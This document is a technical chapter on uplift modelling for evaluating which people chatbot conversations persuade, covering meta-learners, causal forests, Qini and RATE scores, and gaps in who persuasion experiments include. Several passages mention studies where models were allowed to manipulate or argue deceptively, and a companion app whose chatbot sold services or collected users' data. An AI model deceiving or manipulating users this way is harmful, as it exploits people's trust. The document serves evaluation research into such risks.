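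The people most likely to act are sometimes also the ones a treatment moves most, and then predicting who will act works almost as well as predicting uplift. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) found this with data from the advertising company Criteo in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*. They ranked 320,000 internet users by how likely each was to visit an advertiser's site without any advertising, and then by predicted uplift. Both rankings beat a random order. The uplift ranking better identified the few users who responded most, but its advantage disappeared once the selection included more than 10% of users. Showing that the simpler ranking worked almost as well required a randomized experiment.

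The methods below work for any two conditions that researchers assign at random. Researchers can use them to predict whose behaviour the conversation changes, by comparing people who talk to the model against a holdout group. They can also predict whose behaviour changes because the model is allowed to manipulate, by comparing an unrestricted model with a truthful one.

### One model or two

For each person, every method needs the outcome Y, the assignment W (1 for the conversation and 0 for the holdout), and the characteristics X recorded beforehand. Among people with characteristics x, the share who sign is μ₁(x) after the conversation and μ₀(x) without it. The uplift is the difference, τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

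*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) compares several ways of estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. They are called meta-learners because each can use any prediction method internally, such as linear regression or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The S-learner ("S" for single) trains one model on everybody, with W as an extra input alongside age, past signatures and so on. To score a person, it predicts their outcome with W set to 1, predicts it again with W set to 0, and subtracts:

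τ(x) = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)

If the other inputs predict signing much better than W does, the algorithm may make little use of W, which biases the predicted uplift towards zero. This helps when the conversation has no effect on most people, but otherwise it hides real effects.

The T-learner ("T" for two) trains one model on the people who had the conversation and another on the holdout, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. Snap uses this method partly because it is easy to explain to the people who use the scores, as Shi and colleagues note. The method works well when both groups are large and signing follows very different patterns with and without the conversation.

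Its weakness is that the two models make separate errors, which subtraction doesn't cancel. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated people, many untreated people and a true effect of exactly 1 for everyone. The untreated group is large enough to reveal a sudden jump in the outcome at one value of x. Ten people are too few to show the same jump, so the analyst fits a straight line to them. Subtracting one curve from the other gives an estimated effect that jumps, although the true effect is constant.

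### Using each group to fill in the other

The X-learner starts with the same two models and uses them to estimate an effect for each participant. For someone who had the conversation, the estimate is Y − μ₀(X), what they did minus what similar people do without the conversation. For someone in the holdout, it is μ₁(X) − Y.

In group B, a person who signs after the conversation gets a value of 1 − 0.10, or 0.90, and a person who doesn't sign gets −0.10. Neither figure is the true effect of the conversation on that person. But 30% of the group sign, so the average is 0.3 × 0.90 − 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is the correct uplift.

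The X-learner then trains one model to predict these estimates among people who had the conversation, giving τ₁(x), and another among people in the holdout, giving τ₀(x). The final prediction is a weighted average:

τ(x) = g(x)τ₀(x) + [1 − g(x)]τ₁(x)

The weight g(x) is usually the probability of being assigned to the conversation, so the method suits companies that keep their holdouts small. If 90% of users talk to the model, there is plenty of data for estimating μ₁. The estimates for people in the holdout rely on μ₁, so they are more reliable and get 90% of the weight.

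### Doubly robust learners and the R-learner

Another approach gives each person a score that is correct on average, then trains a model to predict the scores from people's characteristics. The simplest score uses only the outcome and the probability e of being assigned to the conversation:

WY/e − (1 − W)Y/(1 − e)

If a fair coin decides, e is 0.5. People who sign after the conversation score 2, people who sign in the holdout score −2, and everyone else scores 0. In group B, 15% of all participants score 2 and 5% score −2, so the average is again 0.20. These scores are very noisy, however. The doubly robust learner reduces the noise by starting from the two models' predictions and correcting them with what the person actually did:

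Γ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + W[Y − μ₁(X)]/e − (1 − W)[Y − μ₀(X)]/(1 − e)

If the predictions for group B are right, someone who signs after the conversation scores 0.20 + 0.70/0.5 = 1.6, and someone who doesn't sign after it scores −0.4. In group A, the correction cuts the variance of the scores from 2.30 to 0.98, so an analyst needs fewer than half as many people to get the same precision.

The scores are called "doubly robust" because they are right on average if either the predictions or the assignment probability is correct. Experimenters set the probability, so poor predictions make their estimates noisier but don't bias them. This holds only if the predictions for each person come from models trained on other people.

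The R-learner is a close relative. It first predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics alone, ignoring which group they are in. Call this prediction m(X). It then looks for the function τ that best explains the remaining variation, by making the sum of this quantity over all participants as small as possible:

[Y − m(X) − (W − e)τ(X)]²

In group B, m is 0.20. The signing rate is 10 points above m for people who had the conversation and 10 points below it for people in the holdout. Since W − e is 0.5 for the former and −0.5 for the latter, an uplift of 0.20 fits both differences.

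Both methods are useful when signing depends on people's characteristics in a complicated way but the uplift follows a simple pattern, because the analyst can choose a simple model for the uplift. The methods help most when people's earlier answers predict their later ones well, which is common for beliefs. They need enough people in each group to train the supporting models.

### Causal forests and honest splitting

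A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 30 or have signed a petition before. An ordinary tree uses questions that separate signers from non-signers, while a causal tree uses questions that separate people with a large uplift from people with a small one. The causal tree then compares treated and untreated people within each final group. A causal forest averages many such trees, each built on a different random part of the data.

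Building a tree involves trying many questions and keeping those with the largest apparent differences in uplift. These differences are partly due to chance, so estimating the uplift from the same people would exaggerate them. Honest splitting avoids this by using one part of the sample to choose the questions and another to estimate the uplift in each final group. *The Best of Two Worlds* (Rößler, Guse and Schoder, 2022) explains that this leaves less data for each task but makes the estimates less biased.

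Causal forests can find effects that occur only in people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as young people who have signed before. They can also provide a confidence interval for each prediction. But every final group needs enough people from both conditions, so forests require a lot of data.

### The same methods in two persuasion experiments

Künzel and colleagues found in simulations that the S-learner, T-learner and X-learner each performed best in some cases. They also applied all three to real experiments on persuasion.

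One experiment tested a letter to voters in Michigan before a 2006 primary election. The letter listed whether the recipient and their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. It went to 38,218 people, while 191,243 others were the control group, and it raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. With so many people and only seven characteristics, the three methods gave similar predictions. All three showed the letter working well on most people, but the X-learner's estimates suggested that it reduced turnout among a small number of people who had voted in only one of the previous five elections.

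The other experiment, in Miami, tested whether ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people. The data covered 501 people, with 26 characteristics for each. The S-learner predicted almost no effect for nearly everyone, the T-learner predicted widely varying effects, and the X-learner's predictions fell in between. The S-learner's predictions were clearly too low, because their average was far below the effect the experiment measured.

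Künzel and colleagues see strong evidence in the X-learner's results that the conversations moved only some of the participants. The original researchers used simpler models and found no such differences between participants. Since three reasonable methods disagreed about the same 501 people, the result is better treated as a hypothesis. Künzel and colleagues recommend checking subgroups on separate data, which is hard to do with so few people.

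### Why transcripts cannot be inputs

An uplift model must not use what people write during the conversation as an input, even though chatbot companies have that data. If the holdout group has no conversation, it has no transcripts to compare. With an active control, both groups have transcripts, but the treatment has already influenced what people wrote.

Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade people to sign a petition but changes no one's decision. Half of the participants support the petition and half are sceptics, and 40% of the supporters and 10% of the sceptics sign either way. In a neutral chat about gardening, half of each group write long replies. In the chat about the petition, 80% of the supporters do, but only 20% of the sceptics.

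Among people who write long replies, 34% sign after the petition chat and 25% after the neutral one. Among people who write short replies, the figures are 16% and 25%. The petition chat only changed who wrote long replies, but an uplift model that used reply length would estimate that the chatbot raises signing by 9 points among people who write long replies and lowers it by 9 points among those who write short ones.

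As with statistical adjustment, researchers can use only what they recorded before random assignment. That can include conversations from the previous month, or even a person's first message, as long as assignment happens after the person sends it.

### Finding susceptible people where there are none

An uplift model can also go wrong with legitimate inputs. For example, a conversation might change nobody's behaviour in an experiment with 1,000 participants, 20% of whom sign with or without it. An analyst divides the participants by age, region and education into 20 groups of 50, and half of each group had the conversation. Chance gives each group's measured uplift a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The group with the highest measured uplift will typically show an increase of about 21 points, and the group with the lowest a decrease of about the same size.

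If the analyst repeated the experiment with new participants, the average uplift among older people in that region would be zero, even though the analyst could easily think of a reason why this group is so persuadable. A machine-learning model can make the same mistake on a larger scale because it searches many more combinations of traits.

In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,000 people, all with a true effect of zero, and trained a random forest on half of them. They then grouped the other half by predicted effect. The predictions differed widely between the groups, but the effects measured in those groups were much closer to zero.

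Evaluators therefore need to test every uplift model on held-out data from people who weren't in the training set. They can't check predictions one person at a time, but they can rank these people by predicted uplift and see whether the conversation had more effect on those near the top.

### Qini curves

The table shows such a test for an invented model. The 2,000 held-out people are divided into quarters, each with 250 people who had the conversation and 250 who did not.

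| Quarter by predicted uplift | Signed after the conversation | Signed in the holdout | Uplift | Extra signatures so far | Expected with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 75 | 25 | 20 points | 50 | 25 |
| Second | 70 | 40 | 12 points | 80 | 50 |
| Third | 70 | 55 | 6 points | 95 | 75 |
| Lowest | 85 | 80 | 2 points | 100 | 100 |

The conversation produced 100 extra signatures, half of them from the quarter of people the model ranked highest. People in the lowest quarter were the most likely to sign, so a conventional model would have ranked them first.

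A Qini curve plots the extra signatures so far against the share of people included. A random ranking gives a roughly straight line, and the Qini coefficient is the area between the curve and that line. If both axes run from 0 to 1, the area here is about 0.19. A model that ranks people no better than chance scores about zero. An uplift curve is a similar plot, and some papers use the terms interchangeably. Software packages scale the area differently, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

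Yadlowsky and colleagues show that the Qini coefficient belongs to a larger family of measures, which they call rank-weighted average treatment effects. These start from how much larger the average effect is among the top-ranked share u of people than among everyone:

TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect overall

TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". In the table, the average effect is 20 points in the top quarter, 16 in the top half and 10 overall, so TOC is 10 points for the top quarter and 6 for the top half. A rank-weighted average treatment effect combines the values for every possible share, using weights α(u):

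RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) TOC(u) du

Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, expressed here in points rather than as a share of the total. Setting α(u) = 1 gives AUTOC, which puts more weight on the people ranked highest. In simulations with 400 people, AUTOC was better at detecting differences when the treatment affected only 10% of them, while Qini was better when it affected at least half. An evaluator who suspects that a chatbot strongly influences a small minority should therefore choose AUTOC before seeing the results.

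If the confidence interval for either measure lies above zero, the effect differs between people and the model has captured some of the difference. An interval that includes zero could mean that people all respond alike, that the model ranks them badly, or that the sample is too small.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also applied these checks to two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, with data on 9,069 and 4,535 patients. They tried five ways of ranking patients. If a ranking needed training, they trained it on one trial and tested it on the other. None did significantly better than a random order. Earlier studies had reported that some patients in these trials benefited more than others. After corresponding with those studies' authors, Yadlowsky and colleagues found problems in methods or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of the findings.

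### Sorted groups

Chernozhukov and colleagues developed a check that is easier to read than a single score. Researchers train a model on half of the participants and use it to sort the other half into groups, such as five, by predicted uplift. They then measure the actual uplift in each group by comparing treated and untreated people, and test whether the top group differs from the bottom one. The check doesn't assume that the model is accurate. If the model is useless, the groups will have similar uplifts.

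They also estimate how far to trust the size of the predictions. If S(x) is the predicted uplift, the slope

β = Cov(τ(X), S(X)) / Var(S(X))

measures how much the true uplift changes, on average, for each point of difference in the prediction. Perfect predictions have a slope of 1 and pure noise has a slope of 0. With a slope of 0.3, two people whose predicted uplifts differ by 20 points should be expected to differ by only 6. Researchers can estimate the slope from held-out data even though they never observe τ for anyone.

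The result may depend on which people are in which half, and an analyst could keep trying new splits until one gives an interesting answer. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the median estimate. They also take the medians of the lower and upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, and treat the result as a 90% interval to allow for the extra uncertainty.

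If the groups do differ, researchers can compare the people in them, for instance by average age or political interest. The comparison describes who was moved but doesn't explain why. The top group might be older because age makes people easier to persuade, or because older participants knew less about the petition's subject.

Machine learning can also miss real differences, especially when a study measures many characteristics of few people. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) describes this problem and gives another way to estimate the uncertainty in sorted groups.

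### When a good score misleads

Marketers designed the Qini coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes such as purchases, but many persuasion studies measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested how well the coefficient works for continuous outcomes. One benchmark combines real data about infants with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. In comparisons of two models on this benchmark, the Qini coefficient scored the more accurate one higher only 52% of the time, close to chance. A measure based on average outcomes in the top-ranked group, and therefore closer to AUTOC, did so 73% of the time.

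Li did not find this problem in two other families of continuous data and could not explain why it occurred in the first. Researchers who measure beliefs should therefore report more than one score and be suspicious if the best model depends on which score they use.

A model can rank people perfectly and still predict effects of the wrong size. If every prediction is 5 points too high, the order of people stays the same, but some people whom the chatbot put off will appear to have been persuaded. Li found that this problem affected decisions about who should get training, using data from a job-training programme. Models chosen by their Qini scores led to decisions no better than those of models chosen at random. Adjusting the cut-off between "train" and "don't train" removed 81% of the loss. Sorted groups help here too, because they show each group's measured uplift alongside its predicted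 uplift.

### What the largest advertising benchmarks show

Criteo has published data from several of its incrementality tests. The current version has 13.98 million records, each with 12 anonymized characteristics. About 85% of the users were in the treatment group. According to Yadlowsky and colleagues, 4.85% of the treatment group visited the advertiser's site, compared with 3.82% of the control group.

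*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) used all these records to compare four methods. The S-learner had the highest Qini coefficient, at 0.376, followed by the X-learner at 0.362 and the T-learner at 0.350. The causal forest scored 0.252, but Singh could run it on only about 280,000 records, which put it at a disadvantage. The 20% of users whom the S-learner ranked highest accounted for 77.7% of the extra visits.

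The result is surprising because the X-learner was designed for experiments with groups of very unequal size, like this one. Singh suggests that the S-learner's tendency to predict small effects protected it from noise. But the differences between the top three are small, and Singh gives no confidence intervals for them. *We Have It Covered* (2025) proposes calculating such intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, and points out that even a curve based on all of Criteo's records is only an estimate of the true curve.

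Predictions for individual users were far less certain than the ranking. The causal forest's 95% confidence interval included zero for 98% of users. Singh calls the 1.9% whose intervals were entirely above zero "confident persuadables" and the 0.1% whose intervals were entirely below it "confident sleeping dogs". But if advertising had no effect on anyone, about 2.5% of accurate 95% intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance. The labels are also too strong because each interval is for the average effect among similar users, not the effect on any one user.

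Smaller benchmarks confirm that no method is reliably best. Rößler and colleagues compared five methods on data from three marketing campaigns, using a score on which random targeting gets 1. Bayesian causal forest had the best score on a Starbucks promotion, 1.55, but it scored −1.51, much worse than random targeting, on a German company's campaign to stop customers from cancelling their contracts. On the German campaign, a standard causal forest scored 1.11 and Rößler and colleagues' own method scored 3.93.

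That campaign slightly reduced the share of customers who stayed, probably because the offers reminded some that they could cancel. An evaluator studying a chatbot that puts some people off would face a similar problem, and should compare several methods on held-out data instead of relying on the one that performed best elsewhere.

Persuasion studies are much smaller than advertising datasets. Criteo's data has about 1,400 times as many records as the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had responses. Shi and colleagues report that Snap trains its models only on experiments with at least 10,000 users in the control group. Neither petition experiment would meet that minimum, because each had about 2,000 people or fewer in its control group.

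Chatbots' larger effects make up for much of this difference. Criteo's advertisements raised visits by about one percentage point, roughly 70 times the standard error. The second petition experiment found an effect of 19.7 points, at least 15 times its standard error. Criteo's data is only about 20 times as informative relative to the size of the effect. A persuasion study of that size might be able to compare a few sorted groups, but it can't make a separate prediction for every combination of a thousand characteristics, as Snap's models attempt to do.

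### How many people the conversation moved

A perfect uplift model would still not reveal how many people the conversation moved. Take the petition experiment with signing rates of 30% and 20%, and let p, s and a be the shares of persuadables, sleeping dogs (who sign only without the conversation) and sure things (who sign either way). Then

a + p = 0.30

a + s = 0.20

The two equations have three unknowns, so they give only a range for p. Subtracting one equation from the other gives p = 0.10 + s. Since s can't be negative, at least 10% of people are persuadable. The first equation gives p = 0.30 − a, so at most 30% are. Both extremes fit the data. Population A in the earlier table of customer types has the minimum of 10%. The maximum occurs if there are no sure things, in which case p is 30%, s is 20%, and the remaining 50% never sign.

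For any signing rates y₁ after the conversation and y₀ without it, the same reasoning gives

max(0, y₁ − y₀) ≤ p ≤ min(y₁, 1 − y₀)

The term 1 − y₀ appears because persuadables don't sign in the holdout, so their share can't be larger than the share of non-signers there.

Ruiz and Madrid Padilla extend such bounds to outcomes on a scale in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022). A researcher could use their method to bound, for example, the share of people whose belief rose by more than 10 points. They also calculate that 5,902 people, divided evenly between two groups, are enough to estimate both bounds to within 5 percentage points with at least 90% confidence. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of each bound more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between the bounds themselves.

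Knowing people's characteristics can narrow the range. If groups A and B from the start of this section are the same size, 45% of people overall sign after the conversation and 32.5% sign without it, so between 12.5% and 45% are persuadables. The range is 5% to 45% in group A and 20% to 30% in group B, which averages to 12.5% to 37.5% overall. A good uplift model can narrow the range further by finding groups in which hardly anyone signs without the conversation, or hardly anyone signs after it.

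The range for the share of persuadables may still be wide. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla trained a causal forest on 50,000 of Criteo's records and used it to sort almost nine million others into 20 groups by predicted uplift. In the top group, where the predicted uplift was above 4.79 percentage points, between 5.42% and 36.62% of users visited the site only because of the advertising, with 90% confidence. Among users with a predicted uplift of 2.71 points or less, at most 4.18% did. The range can be that narrow when few people visit the site, because the persuadables can't outnumber the visitors.

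Testing the same person twice, with and without the conversation, wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who has heard the arguments may remember them in the second test, and someone who has already signed may not want to sign again. An analyst can get a single figure by assuming that the conversation puts nobody off signing, which makes the persuadables exactly 10% in the petition example. That assumption needs evidence, because the Michigan letter raised turnout overall but annoyed some recipients enough that they complained to election officials.

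## Which groups the tests have exposed and which they leave out

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the widest search for susceptible groups. In their contest between models and human experts, they compared participants on 14 characteristics chosen in advance. The models' lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups. After a correction for the number of tests, the size of the lead depended on only two of the 14 characteristics.

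| Characteristic before the conversation | Lead at the 25th percentile | Lead at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy | 8.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Knowledge of the issue | 7.0 points | 5.4 points |

The models had the largest advantage over human persuaders among participants who initially opposed the policy or knew little about it. Of the initial opponents, 48% supported the policy after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

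These figures don't show whom the models moved most, because a lead is the model's effect minus the humans' effect. If a model moves one group by 20 points and humans move it by 16, the lead is 4. If the model moves another group by 10 points and humans move it by 2, the lead is 8, although the model had only half as much effect on that group. To find out who is susceptible, researchers have to compare each subgroup's results with those from the neutral chat.

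The difference by starting opinion may also be partly a ceiling effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 75 can rise by at most 25 points, while someone who starts at 30 can rise by 70. If those were the two groups' starting points, a lead of 8.7 points would be 12% of the possible rise and a lead of 3.7 points would be 15%, which would reverse the order.

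The other 12 characteristics may matter too, since differences between groups are much harder to detect than average effects. Some evidence suggests that the same two characteristics also matter when a model lies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion that adapts to people's physiological signals, cites an experiment in which the effect of models' deceptive arguments depended on people's earlier opinions and on how much they knew and cared about the topic.

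### Different people for different outcomes

The petition experiments changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the petition, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. In the first experiment, they counted anyone who rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale as a supporter.

The two patterns are compatible, because a sceptic can become noticeably less sceptical and still not want to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that a ceiling on the measurements couldn't explain the pattern. But the analysis was exploratory, so its result needs confirming in an experiment designed to test it.

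If this result holds up, there is no single "susceptible" group. An uplift model trained on opinions would rank the sceptics first, and one trained on signatures would rank the supporters first. A developer who used the opinion model to decide whom to protect from pressure to sign would protect the wrong people. Evaluators therefore need to train a separate uplift model for each outcome they care about.

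### What political advertising suggests

Political campaigns have long looked for persuadable voters, but groups of voters seem to differ little in how much advertisements move them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Independents were no easier to move than Democrats or Republicans, and people in closely contested states responded much like people elsewhere.

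The effects did vary somewhat. When Coppock and colleagues calculated them separately by party and type of state, the true effects on opinions of the candidates had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points. That is small on a five-point scale but three times the average effect, and it includes differences between advertisements as well as between people. The evidence that the advertisements affected everyone's vote alike is also weaker than the paper first indicated. The paper reported a p-value of 0.96 for a test of whether the effects on voting differed, and a later correction, *Errata*, changed it to 0.096. The differences are still not statistically significant, but the data no longer fit identical effects almost perfectly.

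These results may not carry over to chatbots. One more advertisement in a presidential campaign has so little effect that there is little room for the effect to differ between groups, whereas a conversation can move opinions by ten points or more. To keep their surveys short, Coppock and colleagues also didn't measure personality or interest in politics.

### Choosing the person and choosing the message

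A persuader can use information about people to decide whom to contact or what to tell them. The table shows invented effects of two messages on two groups of equal size.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12 points | 10 points |
| Group B | 3 points | 2 points |

Message 1 works better in both groups, so tailoring the message gains nothing. But a campaign that can contact only half of these people will do four times as well by contacting group A instead of group B. An experiment that finds no benefit from personalized messages therefore doesn't show that people are equally susceptible.

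Tailoring sometimes helps in advertising. In surveys in 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested many video advertisements for two policies on over 23,000 people, then used the results to choose advertisements for another 5,000. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, reports that choosing by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement raised support by 2 points, a 70% gain would bring that to 3.4. Using more characteristics added no further benefit, and the gain differed considerably between the two policies.

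### How much personal information helps a model

In the largest experiments on language models, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training the model on conversations labelled with personal details, and using those details to choose between candidate replies. These methods added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment.

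Two studies of shorter messages also found no clear benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's politics and demographics did no better than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one.

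Smaller studies have reported larger effects. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements for people with different personalities. Participants saw two at a time, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and rated which was more effective. Among 471 people, those one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extravert's advertisement by an extra 0.29 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness had similar but smaller effects, and agreeableness had none.

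However, this comparison measures which of two advertisements people prefer, not whether either changes their minds. It also compares a message that suits the person with one that doesn't, so part of the difference may come from the unsuitable message putting people off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals that a model had tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals. A company deciding whether to personalize its messages needs to know how much better a suitable message does than a generic one, and that difference could be much smaller than the difference between a suitable message and an unsuitable one.

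The same problem affects the estimate in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) that matching political messages to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. The estimate compares a perfect match with a typical mismatch, and it counts people as persuaded if they rate a message above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale.

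The strongest evidence for personalization comes from real debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people to argue one side of a question against a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. This figure includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human, though it is often quoted as the effect of personalization alone. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, so personalization itself raised them by about 49% (1.81 / 1.22). That effect is still large, but only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same information.

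Personalization may have helped more in this experiment than in *Levers* because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It had to pick an argument, and knowing the person may have helped it pick well. The models in *Levers* could make many claims in each conversation, so they were more likely to include a convincing one even without personal information. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly varying both the length of the replies and the personal information. Until someone does, the best estimate is that personalization produces a small gain in long conversations, because *Levers* is much larger and measured changes in opinion directly.

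Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, caution against treating their null result with GPT-4 as proof that personalization doesn't work. They tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expect later experiments to find an advantage. A model could also learn more useful things about people than their age or party, such as what they fear.

Personalization might also work slowly, by making people more willing to confide in a model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships every day for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had access to the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had neither. People didn't feel closer to the personalized models or accept more impossible suggestions from them. But among people whose model had access to earlier conversations,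 the rate of revealing personal details grew faster, and they accepted somewhat more of the model's plausible suggestions. Both increases come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests.

In the first session, people were less inclined to take the personalized models' advice. The model with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so people can't have been reacting to what it knew about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because the personalized models were given different instructions. The study tested advice rather than attempts to persuade, so its evidence about manipulation is only indirect.

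### Who is missing

All these results come from adults who agreed to take part. The expert-human and petition studies recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 or over through Prolific. In the hidden-incentive experiment by Shen and colleagues, the average age was 42, three quarters of participants were white, and 72% used AI frequently or daily. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, included people in India as well as Britain and the United States. These experiments largely leave out several groups that seem likely to be at greater risk.

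| Group | Why experiments miss them | What could provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Researchers recruit adults and would need parents' consent | Harmless tasks, with the consent of both parent and child |
| People in a mental-health crisis | The risk is high, and they may be unable to give meaningful consent | Tests of extra safeguards, and reports from clinicians |
| People with cognitive impairment | They may be unable to consent, or may fail attention checks | Studies with carers and simpler questionnaires |
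| Heavy users of companion chatbots | A short chat with an unfamiliar model doesn't resemble their usual conversations | Random changes to the chatbot they already use |
| People who decline studies | Nobody can make them take part | Data on complaints and losses that covers all users |

Attention checks may exclude people who are confused, exhausted or distressed, whom a manipulative model might affect most. Researchers remove people who fail these checks because careless answers add noise, and some of those people may just be bored. The expert-human study used GPT-4 to screen participants for how well they engaged with the task. *Tailored to you* excluded 82 people before the first session for signs of inattention, such as giving almost the same answer to every question. Evaluators could report results with and without the people who fail, as long as the check comes before random assignment.

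Research with minors is possible. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. They read two short conversations in which a chatbot comforted a student after classmates ignored the student's ideas. In one, the chatbot used phrases such as "I've got your back", and in the other it said that AI has no feelings. The children trusted the first chatbot more and felt closer to it. Children who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other chatbot or liked both.

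This is a reason to worry about vulnerable children, but it isn't evidence that chatbots manipulate them more easily, because the children read someone else's conversation and nobody tried to change their minds. A follow-up could let them chat with each version about something harmless, such as which of two free books to choose, and measure how often they take the chatbot's suggestion.

Heavy users of companion chatbots present a different problem, because the traits that set them apart may also have led them to use chatbots heavily. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that loneliness was much more common in a sample of chatbot users than among comparable students. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such findings can't show whether chatbots harm people's relationships or isolated people seek out chatbots. The same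 selection bias misled advertisers, and only an experiment can remove it.

Assigning ordinary people to use a companion chatbot doesn't fully solve the problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. But three weeks with an assigned chatbot is very different from a year-long romantic attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions an app where some users had formed such attachments and the chatbot sometimes sold them services or collected their personal data.

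An uplift model can't fill these gaps. If the youngest person in the experiment was 18, a causal forest will predict roughly the same effect for a 13-year-old as for the youngest adults. That prediction will look as precise as any other, although the data include nobody under 18.

### Why averages hide rare, severe effects

Suppose a conversation with a language model leaves the beliefs of 99% of people unchanged and moves those of the other 1% by 60 points on a 100-point scale. The average effect is 0.6 points, so in a large experiment the model would easily pass an equivalence test with a threshold of 2 points. Yet if a million people use the model, 10,000 of them will have their beliefs moved by 60 points.

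Evaluators can look for such cases by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes in the two groups. In this example, perhaps 1.2% of the treatment group changes by more than 40 points, compared with 0.2% of the holdout, who change for other reasons, such as misreading the question. With 5,000 people per group, that difference is about six times its standard error. The comparison shows that the model moved some people very far, but it doesn't identify them.

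Severe harm may be too rare for even this approach to detect. If an experiment exposes 5,000 people to a model and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. (The standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 3/n when none of n people is harmed.) With 10 million users, that rate would mean 6,000 serious harms.

Some harms also happen without the model, which makes the harms it causes harder to detect. Suppose a model leads one person in a thousand to lose their savings. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting this takes about 8,000 people per group if nobody would lose their savings without the model, and about 88,000 if 0.5% would.

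Oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population, helps if researchers know which group is at risk. Suppose all the extra losses occur in a group that makes up 1% of users, and a tenth of that group is affected. If nobody in the group would otherwise lose their savings, about 80 of its members in each arm of the trial would be enough to detect the effect. To estimate the effect on all users, researchers then weight the group by its real share, which brings the estimate back to one in a thousand (1% of 10%).

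Nobody could ethically run that experiment with real savings, so researchers would have to measure a harmless equivalent, such as whether people hand over tokens worth a few pence, or randomly assign who receives protection instead. They also have to guess which group to recruit. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that studies of digital campaigns often find no average effect and neglect the subgroups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment that found no average effect, although subgroups responded differently. Evaluators should therefore choose plausible subgroups in advance.

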